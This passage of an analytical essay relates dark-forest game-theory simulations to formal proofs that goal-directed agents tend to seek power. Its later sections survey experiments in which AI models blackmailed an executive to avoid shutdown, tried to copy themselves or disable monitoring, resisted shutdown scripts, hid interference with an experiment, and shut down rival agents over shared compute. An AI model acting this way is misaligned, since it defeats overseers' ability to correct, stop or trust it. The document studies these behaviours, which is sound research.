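In Ou's second simulation, civilizations arise independently. Each starts small and grows by using resources it may have to share with neighbours, and occasionally its capability jumps fivefold. Larger civilizations are easier to find, and a strike is more likely to succeed if the attacker is stronger than its target. Civilizations use formulas based on Ou's theorems to choose their actions, and they learn how dangerous the universe is by watching what happens to others.

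Ou's simulated civilizations mostly learn to hide. Among those that had lived for at least 100 steps, a median of 10 per cent were broadcasting. But newcomers broadcast at first, because Ou gave them an initial belief that only about one civilization in 200 gets destroyed after someone finds it. When Ou stopped the civilizations from learning, all of them kept broadcasting. So reasoning doesn't make a civilization cautious before it has met anyone, unless it already expects danger. Newcomers' optimism often got them destroyed, and a median of only 13 per cent lived for 100 steps.

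Whether a non-hostile civilization struck first depended mostly on how strong the other one was:

| Civilization it has found | Share it strikes first |
|---|---|
| At least five times weaker | 68% |
| Two to five times weaker | 60% |
| About equally strong | 1% |
| Stronger | 0% |

A simplified version of the formula shows why. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a civilization's own strike works and *q*₂ the chance that the other side's does. As before, *K* is the cost of a strike and *M* the loss from extinction. Striking is better when the chance that the other side will attack is greater than

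1 − *q*₁ + *K*/(*q*₂*M*).

If *K* is 0.0005 of *M*, as in Ou's standard setting, and a much weaker neighbour gives a *q*₁ of, say, 0.95 and a *q*₂ of 0.1, the threshold is 5.5 per cent. Between equals whose strikes work half the time, it is just over 50 per cent. Against a much stronger neighbour, with *q*₁ at 0.1 and *q*₂ at 0.95, it is about 90 per cent. A civilization that puts the chance of attack at 13 per cent would therefore strike the weak neighbour and leave the other two alone.

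The rule and the fear are the same in all three cases, but the behaviour differs. A civilization can treat the same neighbour differently over time, sparing it while they are equals and striking once it has pulled ahead. Even if every intelligent species reasoned this way, we still couldn't predict how one would treat us without knowing its strength relative to ours.

Strikes also become much rarer when a civilization must give up more to launch one. In the standard setting, a non-hostile civilization struck a median of 36 per cent of all the civilizations it found. When Ou made this sacrifice a hundred times as large, the median fell to 1 per cent. In the simplified formula, the same change raises the threshold against the weak neighbour from 5.5 to 55 per cent. Removing all the hostile civilizations left the median strike rate almost unchanged, at 37 per cent. The rate was 18 per cent without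 sudden jumps in capability and 14 per cent when others were likely to see a strike.

Ou also ran a version in which civilizations did not grow and were all equally strong. None struck first, though almost all were still hiding. Of the newcomers, 87 per cent lived for 100 steps, and about 160 civilizations were alive at a time, compared with about 20 in the standard version.

The second simulation gives some support to Luo Ji's worry about technological explosions, but his hunters kill anyone they find, while Ou's mostly kill the weak. The simulated civilizations arise independently, as convergence requires, but Ou gave them all the same formulas and initial belief. The simulation can therefore show what follows if civilizations reason alike, but not whether they would. Neither simulation allows civilizations to form alliances or move, and the standard results of the second depend on strikes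 that use very few resources.

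## Proofs that goals lead to power-seeking, and their limits (2016 to 2026)

Ou's simulated civilizations all reasoned alike and wanted much the same things. Researchers have, by contrast, proved several mathematical results about artificial agents whose goals vary. They define a simplified world and work out how many of the possible goals favour staying alive or gathering resources.

### Taking from places one doesn't care about

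Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published the first such model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). In the model, as Tarsney describes it, the world consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent divides its resources among them. Its choices change the regions and determine what resources it will have at the next step. The agent may care a great deal about some regions and not at all about others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed that it will generally exploit even a region it doesn't care about, as long as this yields more resources than it uses up and the surplus is useful elsewhere.

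Suppose an agent wants as many telescopes as possible on its own planet and has no preference about what happens on the planet next door. That planet has enough metal for ten telescopes, and fetching it uses up enough metal for three. The agent would gain seven telescopes, so it strips the planet. It would leave the planet alone if it valued the forests there at more than seven telescopes, or if the inhabitants could destroy more than seven telescopes in retaliation.

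This agent's motive is what Hobbes called competition. It neither fears nor dislikes its neighbours, and the chain of suspicion plays no part. But the model's rules about regions and resources are quite specific, and Tarsney objects that such a result gives only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

### Power as what an agent could achieve on average

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how often seeking power is an agent's best policy. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. The world has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent chooses an action that moves it to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A goal gives every state a reward, and the agent wants the largest total over time, but later rewards count for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.9,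 a reward one step away counts 90 per cent as much as one now, and a reward two steps away counts 81 per cent as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the largest expected total.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a state *s*, they take many possible goals and work out how well an optimal agent could do from there with each one:

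power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can expect if it starts there. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front converts a total over all time into an amount per step.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4, and with ten it is 10/11.

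Turner and colleagues also proved that an agent has nearly the same power in any two states it can move between at will. On this scale the difference is at most 1 − γ, so a patient agent with γ at 0.99 loses at most 0.01 by taking a step it can undo. Permanent shutdown is a large loss because the agent can't undo it. The same distinction applies to a civilization that has found a neighbour. It can break its silence later, but it can't call back a signal, so a wish to keep options open is a reason to hide. It is also a reason not to destroy the neighbour, which is just as irreversible.

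### Three goals in four

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or go to a junction that leads to three permanent outcomes: tending a library, growing a forest or playing chess. The values it places on these three outcomes and on being off are independent draws from one distribution, with no ties. If the agent is patient, the single step it spends at the junction hardly matters, and it heads for whichever of the four it values most. Each is equally likely to be the best, so three goals in four favour staying on. If the junction led to 99 outcomes, 99 goals in 100 would favour staying on.

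The agent's patience matters because an impatient agent looks only at the next step, so it weighs the junction as just one state against another. If all the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour staying on is exactly 0.5 + 0.25γ. This is about half when γ is close to 0, 62.5 per cent when γ is 0.5, and nearly 75 per cent when γ is 0.99.

The theorem doesn't require random draws. A goal might value being off at 3, the library at 2, the forest at 1 and chess at 0. These four values can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest value in six of them, and staying on is best in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues use "most goals" to mean that, for any starting goal, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most"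 because it allows a tie.

Their proof takes each goal that makes being off the best choice and swaps the values of "off" and "library", which produces a goal that makes staying on the best choice. This swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so at least as many goals favour staying on as favour being off. The argument works whenever the futures open to the agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other, provided the two choices lead to separate parts of the world.

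LeCun and Zador had suspected that people who fear power-seeking machines are treating them like animals with instincts. Turner and colleagues assume no instincts, only an agent that chooses perfectly and a world in which some choices lead to more possible outcomes than others. But they count how many goals lead to power-seeking, which doesn't determine what an agent with a particular goal will do. The agent that gives being off its highest value, 3, switches itself off, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements of its values would have kept it running.

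### Agents that choose imperfectly

No real agent always chooses perfectly, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can end up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right. A procedure chooses among these outcomes based on settings, such as a value for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable if the same rearrangement always turns settings that lead to the ghost into settings that lead to a fruit.

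If there are *n* separate ways to do this, and no two of them produce the same setting, then the earlier "at least as many" becomes at least *n* times as many settings favouring survival as death. For example, with values of 10, 5 and 0, two of the six arrangements favour the ghost and four favour a fruit. In the case with the off state and three lasting outcomes, *n* is 3, which again gives three quarters.

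Many procedures are retargetable, including one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1, and one that picks one of the three outcomes at random. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its settings does not change what it picks.

"Tend to seek power" can mean very little. The random procedure survives two times in three without any drive to survive, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Turner and Tadepalli's warm-up example, from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, is similar. The player has five possible first moves, and an agent that picks the move with the highest immediate reward will choose something other than "down" under at least four fifths of the rearrangements. Nobody would call this a drive to avoid moving down. A larger set of outcomes amounts to power only when the agent has to stay alive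 or gain control to reach it.

The result is more interesting when the procedure is a training method, which takes in rewards and produces an agent. Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method can produce agents for many different tasks. But the agent itself may not be retargetable once training is over, and may keep doing the same thing even if people want it to do something else.

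Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to model trained agents more closely in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They assumed that an agent learns some goal that fits the rewards it received in training, and argued that it will then probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark points out that the result is analytic, not experimental, and that it replaces the assumption that agents choose perfectly with another idealisation.

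Training may still leave a lot of room for either outcome. Suppose an agent has learned to value being off at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then encounters three new lasting outcomes that it might value at anything on that scale. The chance that it prefers at least one of them to being off is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If it has learned to value being off at 0.9, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

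Turner himself no longer relies on the theorem about optimal policies. A critic had told him that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. The critic argued that a human with the best possible brain for reproduction would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help anyone predict what people do. Turner replied that optimal policies were worth understanding because researchers often train agents with methods that provably reach them eventually. He has since written that the critic was right, and that ignoring the point was a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still finds the theorems interesting when they describe the goals an agent represents internally and plans with, rather than the best policy for a reward. The critic's example also applies to aliens, since natural selection could shape a species for billions of years without making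 its behaviour optimal.

### What survives when goals are random

In a paper later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if someone picked its final goals at random. He found that such an agent tends to keep the desires it has, to make choices that give it more choices later, and to leave less to chance, because a coin toss between two outcomes can never be better than both of them. He found no such bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list. According to Clark, Gallow concludes that we should give no better than even odds that the agent will act to promote its own survival.

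This is consistent with the earlier example, where three goals in four favoured staying on only because it led to more places. If the junction led to the library alone, half of all goals would favour being off. An agent with random goals is as likely to want a world without itself as one with itself in it. The bias favours survival only when surviving leaves more choices open, and it doesn't always. For example, the cosmic safety notice in *Death's End* would have let humanity survive by giving up almost everything else it might have done.

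Clark answers that no random draw is needed. If a goal takes time to achieve, as the chess robot's does, shutting the agent down before it has finished makes success less likely. Clark and Gallow differ mainly in which goals they start from, because many of Gallow's random goals don't require the agent to do anything for long. Clark's starting point seems closer to the truth for an evolved species. Such a species would probably care about food and offspring, as Bostrom noted, and it has to stay alive for some time to get food or raise offspring. But Clark accepts that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown strength.

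Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is open to dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to it, because it may have pursued the goal perfectly well before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards. But if Omohundro's chess robot can foresee the change, it still has a reason to keep its goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now.

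### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who worry about AI use one name for three different claims:

| Claim | What it would mean for money |
|---|---|
| Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals | Nearly everyone could do more with more money |
| A wide range of agents will probably pursue power | Most people try to earn some |
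| They will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would try to own everything, whatever happened to others |

Each claim is much stronger than the one above it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, and he hopes to go on receiving a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may turn down a very useful means to one goal because it conflicts with another.

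Luo Ji's argument has to close the same gaps. Nearly every civilization has a use for safety, and most of them probably spend some effort on it, but it doesn't follow that they will kill billions of strangers for a little more of it. Ye's first axiom closes these gaps by assuming that survival outranks everything else a civilization cares about.

People who believe the third claim often add that an AI system's goals will probably differ from what its designers intended. Thorstad agrees that this happens. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys instead and ignored the chests. But some wrong goals are harmless, such as caring slightly too much about green tea. To be as dangerous as the third claim requires, an agent would have to put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or want something else so badly that it outweighed this concern. Thorstad doubts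 that errors this large would survive in systems that understand morality fairly well. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model with tools and a task may not act the way it answers questions.

Thorstad then turns to Turner and colleagues' theorem, which he treats as representative of most of the formal results. The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent might resist shutdown without wanting to rule anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents will take resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to deal with.

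Another objection is that designers could use the same counting argument to steer an agent towards harmless states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. In the small example, the other lasting states are the library, the forest and chess. If Dreamland has nine states, it contains nine of the twelve lasting states, so three goals in four favour going there. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers could make a dangerous machine safe by telling it about Dreamland.

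The natural reply is that no intelligent agent would be fooled, because one number of sheep is much like another. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but thinks it undermines the theorem too. If nine similar states should count as one, we can't count the states on the other side either until we know which differences the agent cares about. We can reasonably assume that the difference between a library and a forest matters for more goals than the difference between seven sheep and eight, but the theorem was supposed to work without assumptions about the agent's goals.

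Thorstad's last objection is that counting the rearranged goals doesn't show how likely they are. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two numbers gives someone who robs old ladies, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the rearrangements make some crime the best choice, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one. His upbringing and moral learning make his original values far more likely than the rearranged ones, and he expects a capable AI system's training to do something similar.

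This objection is strong against anyone who treats the share of rearrangements as a probability. It is weaker when we know little about how an agent got its values, as with aliens. But selection and culture would have shaped their values too, and we have no reason to suppose that those processes would produce every rearrangement equally often.

### Is the thesis too vague to predict anything?

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, October 2026) goes further than Gallow or Thorstad. It describes instrumental convergence as one of many sweeping predictions that people made before they had any evidence, and argues that such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo thinks writers have used the term so loosely that it may never have predicted anything definite, and suspects that no better definition could fix this. On the most favourable reading, Arepo finds it a much worse guide to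 AI behaviour than a good general theory should be, and would replace it with a framework based more closely on evidence. Arepo also worries that the thesis does harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

The complaint about vagueness is fair for much of the informal debate, in which people move between Thorstad's three claims without noticing. Bostrom himself doesn't separate the first two, going straight from what would be useful to what agents are likely to pursue. But "incoherent" is too strong, because Turner and colleagues' definitions are precise enough to support proofs, although it's hard to know whether real agents meet the conditions those proofs require.

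The charge that the thesis encourages warlike attitudes recalls the nationalist readings of Liu's trilogy. In both cases, the harm comes partly from mistaking a claim about what would be useful to an agent for a prediction that it will attack.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea while assuming as little as possible about the agent and its world. The agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches are its own choices, others depend on chance, and every path ends in a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent some probability of reaching each outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's power depends on which lotteries it can choose.

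Tarsney then imagines an agent with a random goal, which assigns a utility to each outcome. The agent maximises its expected utility. He assumes that the random selection of the goal doesn't favour any outcome over another, doesn't rule out any range of goals, and practically never produces an agent that finds all outcomes equally good. An instrumental goal is convergent in the weak sense if a random agent is at least as likely to pursue it as not, in the strict sense if the agent is more likely to pursue it than not, and in the absolute sense if the agent is practically certain to pursue it.

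Whether power is convergent depends on how one set of lotteries is larger than another:

| The larger set... | A random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| contains everything in the smaller set, and more | with a chance above one half |
| extends beyond the smaller set in every direction | almost certainly |
| contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set, and more | with a chance of at least one half |
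| extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | with a chance above one half |

As a simple case of the first row, suppose one path offers a choice between a library and a forest, and the other leads only to a library. An agent that prefers forests takes the first path, while one that prefers libraries chooses by coin toss. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent takes the first path, which gives it more power, three times in four.

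The result in the third row is weaker because the additional options may all be of the same kind. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of one outcome, a 1/3 chance of another and a 1/6 chance of a third. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, but both make the second outcome more likely at the expense of the first. The agent therefore goes down only if it prefers the second outcome to the first. An agent with random preferences is equally likely to go either way, even though going down offers more options.

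Tarsney uses the top two rows to defend several goals on the usual list. A dead agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival therefore adds options without removing any. Free information never removes options either, because the agent can ignore it. Money or energy may make an agent better at achieving almost anything, which resembles the second row. In that case, nearly every agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get more power.

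These arguments depend on idealised assumptions, as Tarsney himself points out, and some of them fail in the dark forest. If a civilization's neighbours react to its existence, doing nothing won't give it the same result as being dead. Gathering information is risky if asking a question reveals where the questioner lives. Almost every real choice involves giving something up, so the top two rows will seldom apply exactly.

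### When power doesn't rank the options

Many pairs of choices don't fit any row of the table, and Tarsney proved that no definition of power can cover them all. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On one path, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving equal odds on the other three. On the other path, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

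| Agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one disaster, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one prize. Both kinds fit Tarsney's assumptions about random goals, and he can make either kind as common as he likes without favouring any particular outcome. Predicting which path a random agent is more likely to take therefore requires knowing more about how its goals arise.

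Civilizations could differ in this way too. One that is content with almost anything except extinction resembles the easily pleased agent, and it has a strong reason to stay hidden. Another might think life is worth little without other minds to talk to, and accept some danger to find them. Both want to keep their options open, but we can't tell from that which will send a message. Ye's first axiom would make every civilization the cautious kind. The axiom is a claim about final goals, and it can't be derived from instrumental convergence.

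### When almost everything is within reach

The gaps matter less to an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both kinds of agent in the table would get 1. No rational agent in his framework can do better than this, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Most agents would therefore pursue it if they had a good chance of success, unless they already expected to do very well without it or the attempt required great sacrifices. Tarsney expects power to be less useful for predicting behavior in a world with many strong agents, where none can hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing power is dangerous.

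A civilization that can destroy its neighbours with little risk to itself may seem to be in this position. Suppose it values its best outcome at 1 and its own destruction at 0, and expects 0.6 if it does nothing. If a strike would either give it near-absolute power or get it killed, it should accept any risk of death below 40 per cent. A contented civilization that expects 0.95 should accept only a risk below 5 per cent. If a reliable weapon reduces the risk to 1 per cent, both should strike, despite their different situations.

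But the ability to destroy things is only part of absolute power. A civilization with such a weapon can destroy its neighbour, but it can't use the weapon to make the neighbour trade, share its knowledge or become a friend. If the civilization's best outcome involves any of these, a successful strike is worth less than 1 and may be worth less than leaving the neighbour alone. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

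Destroying one neighbour also does little for a civilization's power if there are many others. Even Singer's people, despite their weapons, are still at war with their own colonies. If a successful strike raises a civilization's prospects only from 0.6 to 0.62, it should accept a risk of death of at most about 3 per cent, far below the 18.5 per cent chance of a counterattack in Korhonen's example.

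## What AI systems do when threatened or short of resources (2023 to 2026)

Unlike Tarsney's agents, which choose perfectly and get their goals at random, real AI systems get whatever goals they have from training, and companies then decide which systems to sell, copy or retire. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that these decisions amount to a kind of evolution and will favour systems that protect themselves. This challenges LeCun and Zador, who had found it reassuring that machines never went through natural selection. Hendrycks expects machines to go through it much faster than animals did, because a new generation of software might take only minutes.

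### Who does the selecting?

Hendrycks takes his conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Chrome, for example, spread because people preferred it to Internet Explorer, which died out. Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, since companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and imitate rivals' successful products.

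To show how self-preservation could spread, Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to switch off with one that a company has built into its daily operations. Suppose one system in ten is hard to remove. Each year, companies drop 30 per cent of the easily removed systems and 10 per cent of the others, and replace them with copies of the systems that remain. After nine years, most systems are hard to remove, even if nobody designed them to resist removal.

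A natural reply is that developers and buyers do the selecting. Hendrycks counts a product's popularity with users as part of its fitness, so which systems spread depends on what users want. If the companies in the example disliked being unable to remove a system, and dropped 40 per cent of the hard-to-remove systems each year, those systems would become rarer. This is more like dog breeding than natural selection in the wild, and breeders made dogs much friendlier than wolves.

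Hendrycks answers part of this reply by arguing that a system that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is. Competition may also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law". So buyers can breed self-preservation out of AI systems only if they can recognise it and can reject the systems that have it without falling too far behind their competitors. Since 2024, researchers have been trying to find out whether AI systems have it.

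### Blackmail

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment. As Chin describes it, the researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to the emails of a fictional firm. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was also having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

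That figure comes from a test that left the model almost no alternatives. In a similar test before the release of Claude Opus 4, the designers gave the model only two real options, to accept replacement or attempt blackmail (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic said at the time that the model "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means". In the study of 16 models, telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced such behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic had not seen anything like it in real use.

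Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. Apollo gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover from messages that another system would soon replace it. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests and to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent. When Apollo removed the strong wording, attempts to disable oversight fell below 1 per cent. Apollo designed the tests to show what o1 could do, not how it usually behaves.

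Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the blackmail test. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures in newer models from six developers. In one fictional scenario, a model working at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment that would stop a model from saying that it withdraws its consent, but the managers go ahead anyway.

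Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and none of the other ten models hid any. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, and both told the team.

In this case the models were protecting the experiment's subject more than themselves. The rates also can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario mainly while testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that never hid its interference in 20 runs might still do so fairly often. If its true rate were 14 per cent, it would have about a one in twenty chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

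### Resisting a shutdown command

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simpler test by Palisade Research, another organisation that tests AI systems. Palisade asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

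Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. The models had a task to complete, and nobody had told them that being shut down mattered more. The effect of changing the instructions is more informative:

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with it | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | | | 67% |
| Put it above literally any other instruction | | | 2% |

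Chin gives a different figure for Grok 4, about 90 per cent even with strengthened instructions. Thorstad's figures are easier to interpret because they are separated by the wording of the instructions. In Palisade's earlier trials, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 with one. The Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reanalysed the test in 2025. They gave three leading models the strengthened instructions and also told them to allow the shutdown by continuing to request problems. According to Thorstad, none of the models then resisted, even when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. This should have alarmed an agent that valued its own survival. But Chin reports that in Palisade's own tests, models resisted more when told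 that they would never be run again.

Thorstad gives four good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the test. The task involved no serious harm, it was a single task in a single study, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed what remained. But the resistance came mostly from one model only when the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted almost every time. People who give AI systems long tasks will often forget to say what the systems should do if someone tries to stop them.

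### Two agents and no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested agents that could starve. Their simulated world was based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents gather food on a grid, but a language model controlled each agent. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1, a food source provided 50, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt explained these rules and the options of sharing energy or killing others to take theirs, but it didn't include an instruction to try to survive.

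In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, an agent had to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison, which the prompt said would soon kill anyone who stepped on it. These are the shares of trials in which each model attacked, shared energy or followed the order to go for the treasure:

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Obeyed despite poison |
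|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that all the models have survival instincts of some kind, which they learned from human writing. An instinct for self-preservation should make a model both more likely to kill for energy and less likely to walk into poison, but the table doesn't show this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always obeyed the order to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away and usually avoided the poison.

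Avoiding the poison doesn't require an instinct either, and may simply be good planning. Even the models that always obeyed got only about half as far north as they did in a version without poison, presumably because they died on the way. Killing the other agent made less sense as a plan, because it would yield at most 20 units, enough for about 20 more steps in a world with nothing to eat.

The researchers also tried adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may therefore reflect a real survival instinct that a game doesn't trigger. But all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had about six trials with each prompt. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five trials without the sentence and one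 with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still appear about 8 per cent of the time.

### Agents sharing one computer

Agents have since competed over real computing resources. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that encounters between AI agents will become very common as agents take over more work in shared code and markets. In one Anthropic experiment, several agents on the same system had to translate the same program into different programming languages. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that nobody had told the agents about each other at first. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that the others were deliberately sabotaging their work, and they started fighting.

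This resembles the first link in Liu's chain of suspicion, because the agents mistook incompatible orders for hostile intent. But unlike Luo Ji's hunters, they were close enough to talk. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, newer models such as Claude Mythos learned to settle 98 per cent of these conflicts by negotiation, although their first reaction was still to attack.

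IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's risk assessment of August 2026, describes a more direct struggle over resources. Anthropic had set several copies of Claude Mythos 5 to work on maths problems and accidentally made them share files, tools and a limited allowance of computing services. Some agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic considered this consistent with acting destructively to achieve a goal that people had set. The agents had an instrumental reason to fight, since each needed the shared allowance to finish its problems.

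### Does training for success make it worse?

If instrumental convergence applies to language models, one might expect models with more training in achieving goals to show more self-protective behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this with InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark of 76 tasks. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be well behaved, and deception. Another AI model scores how far each answer expresses the kind of reasoning being tested, and the benchmark reports the percentage of answers that score at least half marks.

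Alparslan and colleagues applied the benchmark to 16 versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. The model first learned to imitate sample answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers to problems a program could check, for example in maths and coding.

| Point in training | Share of self-protective answers |
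|---|---|
| After imitation | 25% |
| After learning preferences | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

The rate of self-protective answers rose at first, then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the model that had only learned to imitate and the final model, 13 answers stopped being self-protective and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the decline looks real. A larger model also had a lower rate at the end of reinforcement learning (22 per cent) than after imitation (36 per cent).

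The peak is less certain because a second AI model, judging the same answers, agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of those from step 200, compared with 88 per cent of those from the final model. The benchmark measures what a model writes about imagined situations, and a model that writes less about evading shutdown might still evade it. Even so, the result counts against the simple prediction that more training to reach goals produces more self-protection.

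### Why models resist

Chin thinks the behaviour comes from pursuing a goal, as Omohundro predicted, and not from a wish to live. o1 made fewer attempts when Apollo weakened its goal, which fits this explanation. The DeepMind result partly fits too, because a model whose only goal is to get the maths problems solved has no reason to resist being replaced by a more capable system that will probably solve them.

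But even a model with a reason to finish its maths problems may prefer to obey. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk but drops it when he asks.

Unclear instructions explain much of Palisade's result but less of the blackmail, because no sensible reader would take an ordinary business task as permission to threaten people, and some models did so even after the researchers had forbidden it.

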